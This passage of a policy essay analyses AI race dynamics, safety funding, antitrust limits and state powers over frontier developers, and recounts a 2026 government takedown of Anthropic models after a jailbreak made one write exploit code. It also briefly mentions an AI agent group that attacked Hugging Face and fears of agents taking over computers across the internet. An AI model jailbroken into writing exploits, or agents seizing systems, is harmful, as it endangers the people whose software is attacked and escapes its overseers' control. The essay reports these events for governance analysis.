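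The 2026 grants and the annual budgets of these public bodies come to roughly $2 billion, less than 1 per cent of Jones's $310 billion. That total excludes developers' own safety budgets, which outsiders can only guess at. Even if developers spent ten times as much as everyone else combined, the total would be only about 7 per cent of the $310 billion. For comparison, OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

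Jones's figure covers more than research spending. He compares it with what the United States gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic, about 4 per cent of GDP, mostly in lost output, to limit a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Slowing AI development, which Jones's slides from August 2025 list as a possible way to reduce the risk, would also mean lost output. The gap between $2 billion and $310 billion therefore doesn't show that research grants should grow 155-fold.

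### Developers already pay for some of it

Companies do a lot of safety research because businesses will not buy a model that leaks data or ignores instructions. The research therefore has commercial value and is not a pure public good. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic its highest overall grade, partly for technical research, and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades. Those three companies can read what Anthropic publishes, so the pattern is consistent with free-riding, although weak safety practices could have other causes.

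Published work may give a misleading picture of the research companies do. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used an AI model to classify the titles of 378 publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The share about safety rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic. But readers pointed out that the count missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and that developers rarely publish research that improves their best models. One added that many developers still publish commercially useful safety work.

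Commercial motives also shape larger gifts. OpenAI pledged $1 billion worth of AI tools, training and technical help to protect essential American services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia promised British safety researchers $250 million of computing over five years, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety*. Both gifts could do real good and also encourage people to use the donors' products.

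These examples limit the case for public funding but don't refute it. Samuelson's condition implies that companies will do too little safety research, even if they do a lot. The shortage is probably worst for research whose findings would help competitors or embarrass the developer, and for research on models that nobody sells yet. Public funders should start there, because a grant for work that a company would have done anyway adds nothing.

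### Safety research that speeds up AI

Some safety work also makes AI more capable. Training models on human feedback reduced harmful answers but also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. Blomquist and colleagues call this "safety-capability entanglement" and note that it can make governments reluctant to share safety methods with rivals.

Samuelson's sum must include any such harm. If a study makes current models safer but leads to more dangerous ones a year sooner, its total benefit could be small or negative. A general subsidy for "AI safety" would then pay for the wrong work, so funders need to judge each project's likely effect on capabilities.

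Extra money can also fail because skilled people are scarce. If a government doubled its grants overnight, some of the money would go to higher salaries for the same researchers. Training new ones takes years, which is a reason to increase funding steadily and start early.

### Public money and public direction

A state can fund research without controlling developers. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, recommends spending on alignment when politics blocks regulation. Jones suggests taxing GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, to pay for safety research. A government would have to collect the tax, but developers would still decide what to build and release.

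Choosing which safety research to fund gives a government a modest way to steer AI. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million that includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A public body can spend this money on questions that matter to everyone, including those with no commercial value.

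But public funding cannot buy everything that safety research needs. A developer may refuse to release incident records at any price a research agency could pay, and independent researchers cannot test an unreleased model unless its developer gives them access. The public-goods argument therefore supports some compulsion, such as requiring developers to report incidents and give qualified testers access to unreleased models.

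Safety research can also stop being a public good under government control. The US centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has stopped publishing its research, and officials have asked its staff to report informally to the White House, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Taxpayers still pay for the work, but other researchers cannot learn from it. Some results, such as instructions for making a weapon, should stay secret, but a legal duty to publish the rest would protect the public's benefit better than leaving the choice to officials.

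None of this gives the state a reason to decide which models developers may release. But funding has limits, because a safety method can be burdensome to use even if its details are freely available. Suppose a publicly funded team finds a test that catches dangerous behaviour but delays each release by three months. Every developer could use the test free of charge, but any that did would still have to accept the delay, and another research grant would not change that.

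## Why competing developers may need one binding rule

Suppose two developers, A and B, compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each can run the free safety test that delays a release by three months. If both run the test, they split the market evenly with no risk of a catastrophe. If only one skips it, that developer reaches customers first and takes $90 billion, but there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that destroys both businesses. If both skip it, they again split the market evenly, but the chance of a catastrophe rises to 40 per cent. Each developer's expected earnings are its share of the market multiplied by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

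| | B runs the test | B skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| A runs the test | $50 billion each | A $8 billion, B $72 billion |
| A skips the test | A $72 billion, B $8 billion | $30 billion each |

Developer A earns more by skipping the test whether B runs it ($72 billion against $50 billion) or skips it ($30 billion against $8 billion). B faces the same choice, so both skip the test and expect $30 billion each, although they could expect $50 billion each if both ran it. Game theorists call this kind of collective-action problem a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to run the test does not solve it, because each developer gains $22 billion by breaking the promise. A penalty of more than $22 billion for skipping the test would solve it. Both developers would be better off, because they would both run the test and neither would have to pay the penalty.

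The result depends on the numbers. If being the only developer to skip the test carried a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, it would bring in only $45 billion, so each developer would run the test if it trusted the other to do the same. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, credits Abraham, Kavner and Moon with the general result that restraint is stable once the cost of a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. The developers would then need reassurance about each other more than penalties.

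Tan doubts that fear of a catastrophe holds developers back once a race is under way. If B is going to release its model anyway, A faces the danger from that model whether or not A waits. The possible loss is the same either way, so only the prize affects A's decision. This argument requires that A's own restraint does little to reduce the total risk, but in the table above, A's restraint halves it.

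### How rivalry reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) presents an early mathematical model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so taking more precautions lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

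A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose none of the *n* teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises that chance by *ε/μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing to a rival, so the gain is *εse/μ*. The cost is the extra risk of a disaster if the team wins, which is *ε/n*. Setting the two equal gives the safety level that every team chooses:

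s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. Adding teams lowers safety because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same.

The result depends on what teams know about capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks to compensate. If teams know everyone's, the strongest always wins, but its safety level is only its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With *e* at 1, *μ* at 2 and a lead of 0.3, the winner runs a 70 per cent risk of disaster.

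| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams lowers the danger when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that take risks. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

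Making developers publish their capabilities can be useful, even though the finding about information seems to count against it. The teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot react to each other afterwards, but real developers can speed up or slow down when they see what a rival is doing.

### How much a common rule could slow the race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much faster competing developers move than they would under a rule that bound them all. In the model, three developers divide their computing between customers, safety research and capability research, which makes models more powerful. Safety research always gets 5 per cent, so each developer chooses only how much of the rest goes to capability research. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends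 when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

In the baseline, developers put 50 per cent of their computing into capability research and the takeoff lasts 18 months. For any other research share *x*, its length *T* follows from this formula, where *x₀* and *T₀* are the baseline values:

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Gan sets *ε* at one half, so a developer needs four times as much computing to double its research speed. He sets *γ* so that research capacity doubles every 12 months at a fixed share. With *x* as a percentage, the formula becomes:

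2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

If a developer halves its research share to 25 per cent, the square root is 1.41 and the last bracket is 1.83. The right-hand side is then 3.59, so *T* is 22.1 months. Halving research therefore delays arrival by only about four months. The developer's computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so it has more available for the later work.

The hazard is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe strikes, given that none has happened yet. Some of it comes from having dangerous models in use and some from training new ones that nobody understands yet. Safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both:

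hazard = (danger from current models + danger per step × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36 per cent of what it would have been. This is the only reason delay helps. If developers learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would just mean living with dangerous AI systems for longer, and in the model competing developers would not choose it, nor would a common rule require it.

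The developers also compete for a commercial prize. Each month of head start improves a developer's odds of beating a rival by about 8 per cent. A developer a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three are level.

Gan then calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly rates, before developers accept it. Under a common rule, the reduction must be at least 0.0025 to compensate them for receiving their profits later. A racing developer would require a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds, which raises the requirement to 0.0075. The rest makes up for its lower chance of winning the prize. A common rule removes this last part because everyone slows down together and nobody's odds change.

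| Arrangement | Computing used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

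One developer acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 per cent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 57 per cent, a drop about a quarter as large as the one under the common rule.

Liability would not be enough either. Gan tests a case in which each developer takes into account all the hazard its own research adds, which is roughly what an ideal liability law would achieve. The probability of catastrophe drops sharply, to 33 per cent, but competition for the prize keeps it well above 5.8 per cent.

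The 75 per cent is an input to the scenario, not an estimate of the real risk. Gan takes it from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When he runs the model with 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 per cent, and the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

The 50 per cent research share is also an assumption. Gan sets the strength of the contest so that racing developers choose this share, so the model is not evidence that real developers race this hard. No contest strength produces the share if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, if the takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, or if a 12-month pause reduces the risk too little. Median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent, which is below the first limit, although those estimates do not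 assume a full-speed takeoff.

The race could continue despite these failures. If the risk were very low, developers would put more than half their computing into capability research even without a prize. In a short takeoff with the baseline contest, they would put in the maximum of 95 per cent.

The most striking result involves an extreme policy, since a research share of 0.06 per cent is close to a ban on capability research for almost six years. A government would be more likely to adopt something like the 12-month version, which still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe in this scenario. Gan's common rule also maximises only the developers' profits. The public would also count its losses from a catastrophe, which favour going slower, and its benefits from better AI, which favour going faster.

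### Calls for pacing and the White House Accord

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In the payoff table's terms, Anthropic had promised to run the test whatever B did, then withdrew the promise for cases where B might overtake it.

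Seven months later its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has advanced much faster since the summer because it now helps build its successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet. He wants developers to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

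Amodei's plan has three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic has committed to doing unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as writing that regulating all US frontier companies would work best, because it also covers those "unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

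Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon supported the proposal. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would need. The executives' support is consistent with the payoff table, where both developers skip the test but would welcome a rule requiring both to run it.

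Amodei may have a commercial motive for wanting a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a leading company may gain if everyone slows down. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry police itself. These concerns are a reason to give a public authority control of the pace, since the argument for a common rule does not depend on Amodei's motives.

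On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check their controls, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge of the process. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The accord has no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

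It also contains no penalties or limit on speed. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in his model, because each developer would gain as much as before from going faster. Audits might still push developers to do more safety research. If all three raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of their computing, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 per cent. They would undo part of the benefit by raising capability research to 75 per cent of their computing. With the same safety effort and a common rule on capability research, the probability would be 4.1 per cent.

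According to the accord, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This would make the audits compulsory, but each developer could still choose how fast to develop AI. The audits could be more useful as preparation for a later rule. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any pacing commitment. An auditor who is already familiar with a company's computing could also check whether it complies with a limit on research.

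### Why antitrust law hinders a private agreement

Even if the developers trusted one another, an agreement to slow down could be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back their next models for six months, customers would have to wait for better products and the companies could keep charging for old ones. Customers could sue for three times their losses, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges in the clearest cases of collusion.

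American authorities have challenged an agreement to slow innovation before. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. The case shows why courts distrust such agreements, since competitors may hold back a technology to save money and leave the public worse off.

A good motive may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the claim that competition itself was the danger. AI developers who agreed to slow down would make a similar argument.

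Antitrust law is more permissive toward cooperation on safety standards. Gan notes that under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying joint research and standard-setting instead of automatically ruling them illegal. A shared test for dangerous capabilities might therefore be lawful even if a shared release date would not be. But the boundary between lawful and unlawful cooperation is uncertain, and the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that even the regular meetings planned under the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns.

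Amodei wants an antitrust waiver so that companies can agree on limits, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Even if the request is sincere, a waiver would only make the agreement legal. Each developer would still gain by secretly breaking it, and the companies would decide among themselves how much progress the public gets. A binding rule avoids both problems. It also needs no waiver, because developers that obey a law are not making an agreement with each other, and the Supreme Court has long allowed competitors to lobby for legislation together.

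### Could restraint hold without a rule?

Developers might slow down out of self-interest if each knew the others would respond to its actions. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily in the background, and once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the firms are equally advanced, each can pause while the other pauses, knowing that breaking the pause would restart the race.

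When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the two simple strategies compared. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can last, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. When the danger is high, restraint can last but all-out racing cannot. Faster safety progress and more patient firms also favour restraint.

Both firms prefer joint restraint only if the danger exceeds a certain level. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and let *α − β* be the rate at which profits grow when both race. Restraint is better for both when the hazard from racing is at least:

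(1 − g)(α − β)

If racing would raise profits by 20 per cent a year and safety advances at half the top speed, the hazard must be at least 10 per cent a year before firms that consider only their own profits will restrain themselves. That is a demanding condition, so although the model supports the claim that developers can sometimes restrain themselves, they may start later than the public would want.

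Secrecy makes restraint harder because a firm that can hide its best models for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. This result is the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' because, in this model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond in time to make cheating unprofitable. A government might therefore help by requiring developers to disclose their internal capabilities, without setting a speed limit. This would work best when the danger is intermediate and the firms need reassurance. When the danger is low, they would race even with full information. The model has only two firms, and with more, each would have more rivals to watch.

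Gan finds another way to slow the race without a speed limit. If every developer immediately published all its capability findings, none could get ahead, so competition for the prize would disappear. Each developer would also take the full hazard into account, because its research would speed up everyone's progress and add to a danger they all share. In the model, developers would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

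This requires developers to publish everything immediately. A delay of a few months would restore part of the head start, and a developer that kept some research secret would again have a reason to speed up. Developers would be unlikely to publish everything unless a rule required it, so the state might end up enforcing openness instead of a speed limit. Publication would also give the findings to criminals and foreign competitors, neither of which Gan's model includes.

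### Developers in other countries

A national rule can bind every developer in the country without stopping the race abroad. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a physicist and former senior official at the US Department of Energy, makes this central to his case against using regulation to control AI development. He argues that no country can limit what others build. If the United States slows its own developers and China does not, he writes, the result is "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution".

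He thinks a treaty would probably fail too. Countries tend to keep agreements only when they give up little by doing so, and AI could bring military power as well as economic growth. Democracies with open institutions would find it hard to cheat in secret, while authoritarian states could ignore the limits unnoticed. AI also brings benefits such as better medical diagnosis, so voters may not tolerate a long slowdown even if their government has promised one.

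Alberto reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing called it a "Cold War playbook". If each government believes the other will race, the payoff table applies to countries as well as companies, and there is no authority above governments to impose a penalty.

Verification is the hardest part of any agreement between states. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and radioactive material, and satellites can count missiles. But a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions, so outsiders cannot easily see how fast a country's AI is improving. The New Indian Express compares pacing AI development with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them.

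Koonin overstates one part of this argument when he writes that a credit card and a cloud account are enough to develop dangerous AI in a bedroom. This may be true of smaller models, but few organisations can match OpenAI's $50 billion computing commitment for 2026, and computing on that scale requires large data centres that other countries can find. A treaty could therefore start by counting data centres and chips. To check what the machines were doing, inspectors would need to enter the sites or have monitoring equipment inside them, and rival governments might refuse both.

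The threat that developers will move abroad is also weaker than it looks. Koonin says that developers, unlike banks, don't need a charter or access to the central bank, so one that is unhappy with its supervisors could relocate or release its models openly. But a developer that moved would still need chips, electricity and customers. It would also need a long time to replace its large data centres and could lose access to the American market.

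Koonin still supports some domestic rules. He would require frontier developers to keep records of their capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body, which could demand fixes before a problem became a crisis. For agreements between states, he prefers narrow bans on uses such as AI-designed biological weapons or attacks on nuclear command systems. These harmful uses are easier to distinguish from beneficial ones, so governments have more reason to keep the agreements.

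A country that is behind might also slow down if it took the danger more seriously. The New Indian Express describes a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader is willing to pause but the country behind it races to catch up. In the model, that situation ends when the country behind takes the harm from a catastrophe more seriously, but not when its chip supply is cut. Sharing evidence from incidents such as the Hugging Face breach could therefore encourage restraint more than export controls would, if the other government believes the evidence.

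Without an international agreement, how long a national rule can safely delay development depends on how far ahead the developers it binds are. If American developers are a year ahead, a six-month delay for safety work leaves them in front, but a two-year delay lets developers the rule does not cover overtake them. Gan's 69-month takeoff would require foreign developers to slow down too. A shorter delay may still be worthwhile because it removes the pressure American companies put on one another, and Amodei thinks even an extra year would make a real difference to safety.

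## The powers only a state can use

In the earlier example of two competing developers, the common rule needed a penalty of more than $22 billion. No trade association could collect that from a member that would rather leave. Customers can cancel contracts, insurers can refuse cover and investors can sell their shares, but a developer that does not need them can ignore them. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in a territory. A developer cannot opt out of that authority while it stays in the territory, and sometimes it cannot do so even after it leaves.

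### From disclosure to takeover

The mildest of these powers is to demand information. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it require documents from a developer whenever it needs them to check compliance. A developer that refuses, or gives false answers, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* points out that neither the Act nor its official guidance specifies how far a company must reduce a risk. The Commission may therefore find it easier to learn what a developer did than to prove it did too little.

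Inspection lets officials check the answers for themselves. Under Article 92, the Commission can test a model directly, and even ask for its source code, if the documents are not enough or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. The article does not mention entering a developer's buildings, but a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026 would let the US Energy Department inspect AI data centres and subpoena their records, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The department would not need to suspect wrongdoing, because it would have to report on every AI data centre each quarter.

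A licence shifts the burden to the developer, which must get permission before it acts. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal comes close to this. Developers whose systems exceed a computing threshold would have to submit them for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Those that failed to comply would be fined at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, propose a full licence based on independent audits, with automatic approval if officials don't act within a set time, as in American merger review. The deadline would protect developers from slow officials, but it could also let a dangerous model through if an overworked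 office didn't review it in time.

A power to suspend lets officials stop a model that is already in use. Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary halt the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The secretary could act before anyone is hurt. In Europe, Article 93 of the AI Act already lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

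An order to suspend is useless if the developer can't switch the model off. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Homeland Security Department a similar emergency power, so it would also require developers to maintain the ability to shut their models down, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

In September 2026, Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines this as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", could easily be modified to do so, or could disempower humanity. A prosecutor might argue that some existing models already meet the first part of this definition. According to The Standard, the bill would also bar developers from training or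 modifying any system that used at least 10^25 operations, or releasing one that was not already out, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the FRONTIER Act. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. When the sponsors unveiled the bill, Associated Press described it as unlikely to pass. All these American bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless it passes them first.

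The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the law people mention most often when discussing a government takeover. It lets the president order a company to accept government contracts and fulfil them before any others, if the president judges that national defence requires it. President Biden used the Act in 2023 for something much milder, requiring developers to report their largest training runs, and President Trump later revoked that order.

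The Act would probably not support the confiscation that Ackerman proposes. The original version let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that part to expire in 1953. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. The Constitution also requires the government to compensate owners for property it takes. A president could use the current Act to make OpenAI serve the government before other customers, but would need a new law to take over the company.

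### When a fine is large enough

The economist Gary Becker analysed lawbreaking as a choice between costs and benefits in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). On this view, a company that cares only about money will obey a rule if the penalty *F*, multiplied by the chance of detection *p*, exceeds the gain *G* from breaking it:

p × F > G

A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined at most $1.5 billion under the EU's 3 per cent limit. If the Commission detects half of all violations, the expected fine is at most $750 million. If the developer's next model would add $5 billion a year to its profits, or about $13.7 million a day, it would gain from breaking the rule if doing so brought the release forward by more than 55 days.

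| Chance of detection | Expected fine | Head start worth the same amount |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $150 million | 11 days |
| 50% | $750 million | 55 days |
| 90% | $1.35 billion | 99 days |
| 100% | $1.5 billion | 110 days |

The safety test that delays a release by three months would cost this developer about $1.25 billion in profits, so the developer would skip it if the EU detected only half of violations. To deter it, the EU would have to raise the maximum fine to 5 per cent of turnover or detect 83 per cent of violations. If skipping the test gained the developer $22 billion, as in the earlier example, the fine would have to be 88 per cent of turnover at 50 per cent detection.

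These figures hold only if the Commission always imposes the maximum fine. It may impose less, and appeals can delay payment for years. But a developer that breaks the rules may also lose customers and staff, which would give it more reason to comply than the formula implies.

A power to stop a release reduces what a developer can gain from a violation. Suppose the Commission can recall the model a week after release if it detects the violation. The developer then has a 50 per cent chance of keeping the full $1.25 billion and a 50 per cent chance of keeping only a week's profits, about $96 million. Its expected gain falls to about $673 million, which is less than the expected fine of $750 million, so the 3 per cent fine that was too small on its own is now enough to deter the violation.

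The order still needs a penalty behind it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that defied an emergency order would pay up to $10 million per violation for each day. If prosecutors counted one violation a day, the developer in the example could pay the fine and still make $3.7 million a day. Two other provisions would make defiance much less attractive, even to a company that treats fines as a business expense. A court would have to order compliance once the government showed a violation, and anyone who wilfully broke the order, including the chief executive, could go to prison for up to 10 years.

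Stopping a release also prevents harm that no fine could repair. But a mistaken suspension does more harm than a mistaken fine, because it deprives every user of the product rather than just moving money from a company to the government.

### The Fable and Mythos directive

The US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 is the clearest test so far of a state's power to stop a frontier model. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Amazon researchers then found a "jailbreak", a way past a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary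 Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models.

Officials tried for hours early on Friday to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, without success, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source told Axios that the government then phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and mentioned only a "national security threat". The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic gave foreign nationals access without a licence. Anthropic then suspended both models for everyone.

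Two weeks later, the department relaxed the rule for Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign staff use the model without a licence, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline while Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic also promised officials early access to its most capable models, computing power for government research and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day.

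Anthropic says the danger was small. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. On the day of the order, Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new frontier releases.

The government has given more than one explanation. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that another part of the department assesses models, S&P Global reports. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that other officials complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the recent executive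 order on AI and cybersecurity. The order's testing scheme is voluntary, so ignoring it would not break the law. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) adds reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access. Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent by Blocking* (2026) cautions that this account rests on a single source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it.

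### Speed without reasons

The episode supports the claim that some decisions need state force. Hours of persuasion had no effect, but a letter backed by criminal penalties got both models taken offline the same day. Amazon had found the problem but could only report it.

It is much less clear whether the shutdown made anyone safer. Hoefer distinguishes two standards that officials might have applied: restricting a model only if it gives an attacker something new, or restricting any model with a dangerous capability, since nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. The June directive is hard to explain under either standard. Fable 5 gave attackers little that was new, if Anthropic's tests are right, and a standard based on capability alone should also have led officials to restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could do the same things. Anthropic has an interest in these test results,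 and officials may have had better evidence. But the department did not even publish its letter, which gave no reason for the restrictions. Bloomberg published it four days later, according to the Harvard Law Review.

The law the department used was also poorly suited to the danger. Lawfare considers the legal basis at least plausible, unlike the government's attempt earlier in the year to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But Reddie notes that the model never left the country, and only access to it crossed the border. Export rules also distinguish users by nationality, although a jailbreak works for anyone who knows it. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, American criminals could have kept using Fable 5 while the company's own foreign engineers could not.

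Beier and MacCarthy, writing for the Brookings Institution, a think tank whose donors include Google, describe this power as an opaque "kill switch". They want Congress to hold export directives to the same standards as the rest of AI law. Otherwise, they argue, the executive branch will ignore any new AI statute and keep sending letters. The FRONTIER Act shows what a power with rules might look like.

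| | June directive | Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | None in the letter | A stated basis at first, then a written finding with facts |
| Warning | A 90-minute deadline by phone, according to an Anthropic source | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too urgent |
| Duration | "Until further notice" | Up to 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal |
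| Publication | None by the department | Final orders and decisions to lift an order, with redactions |

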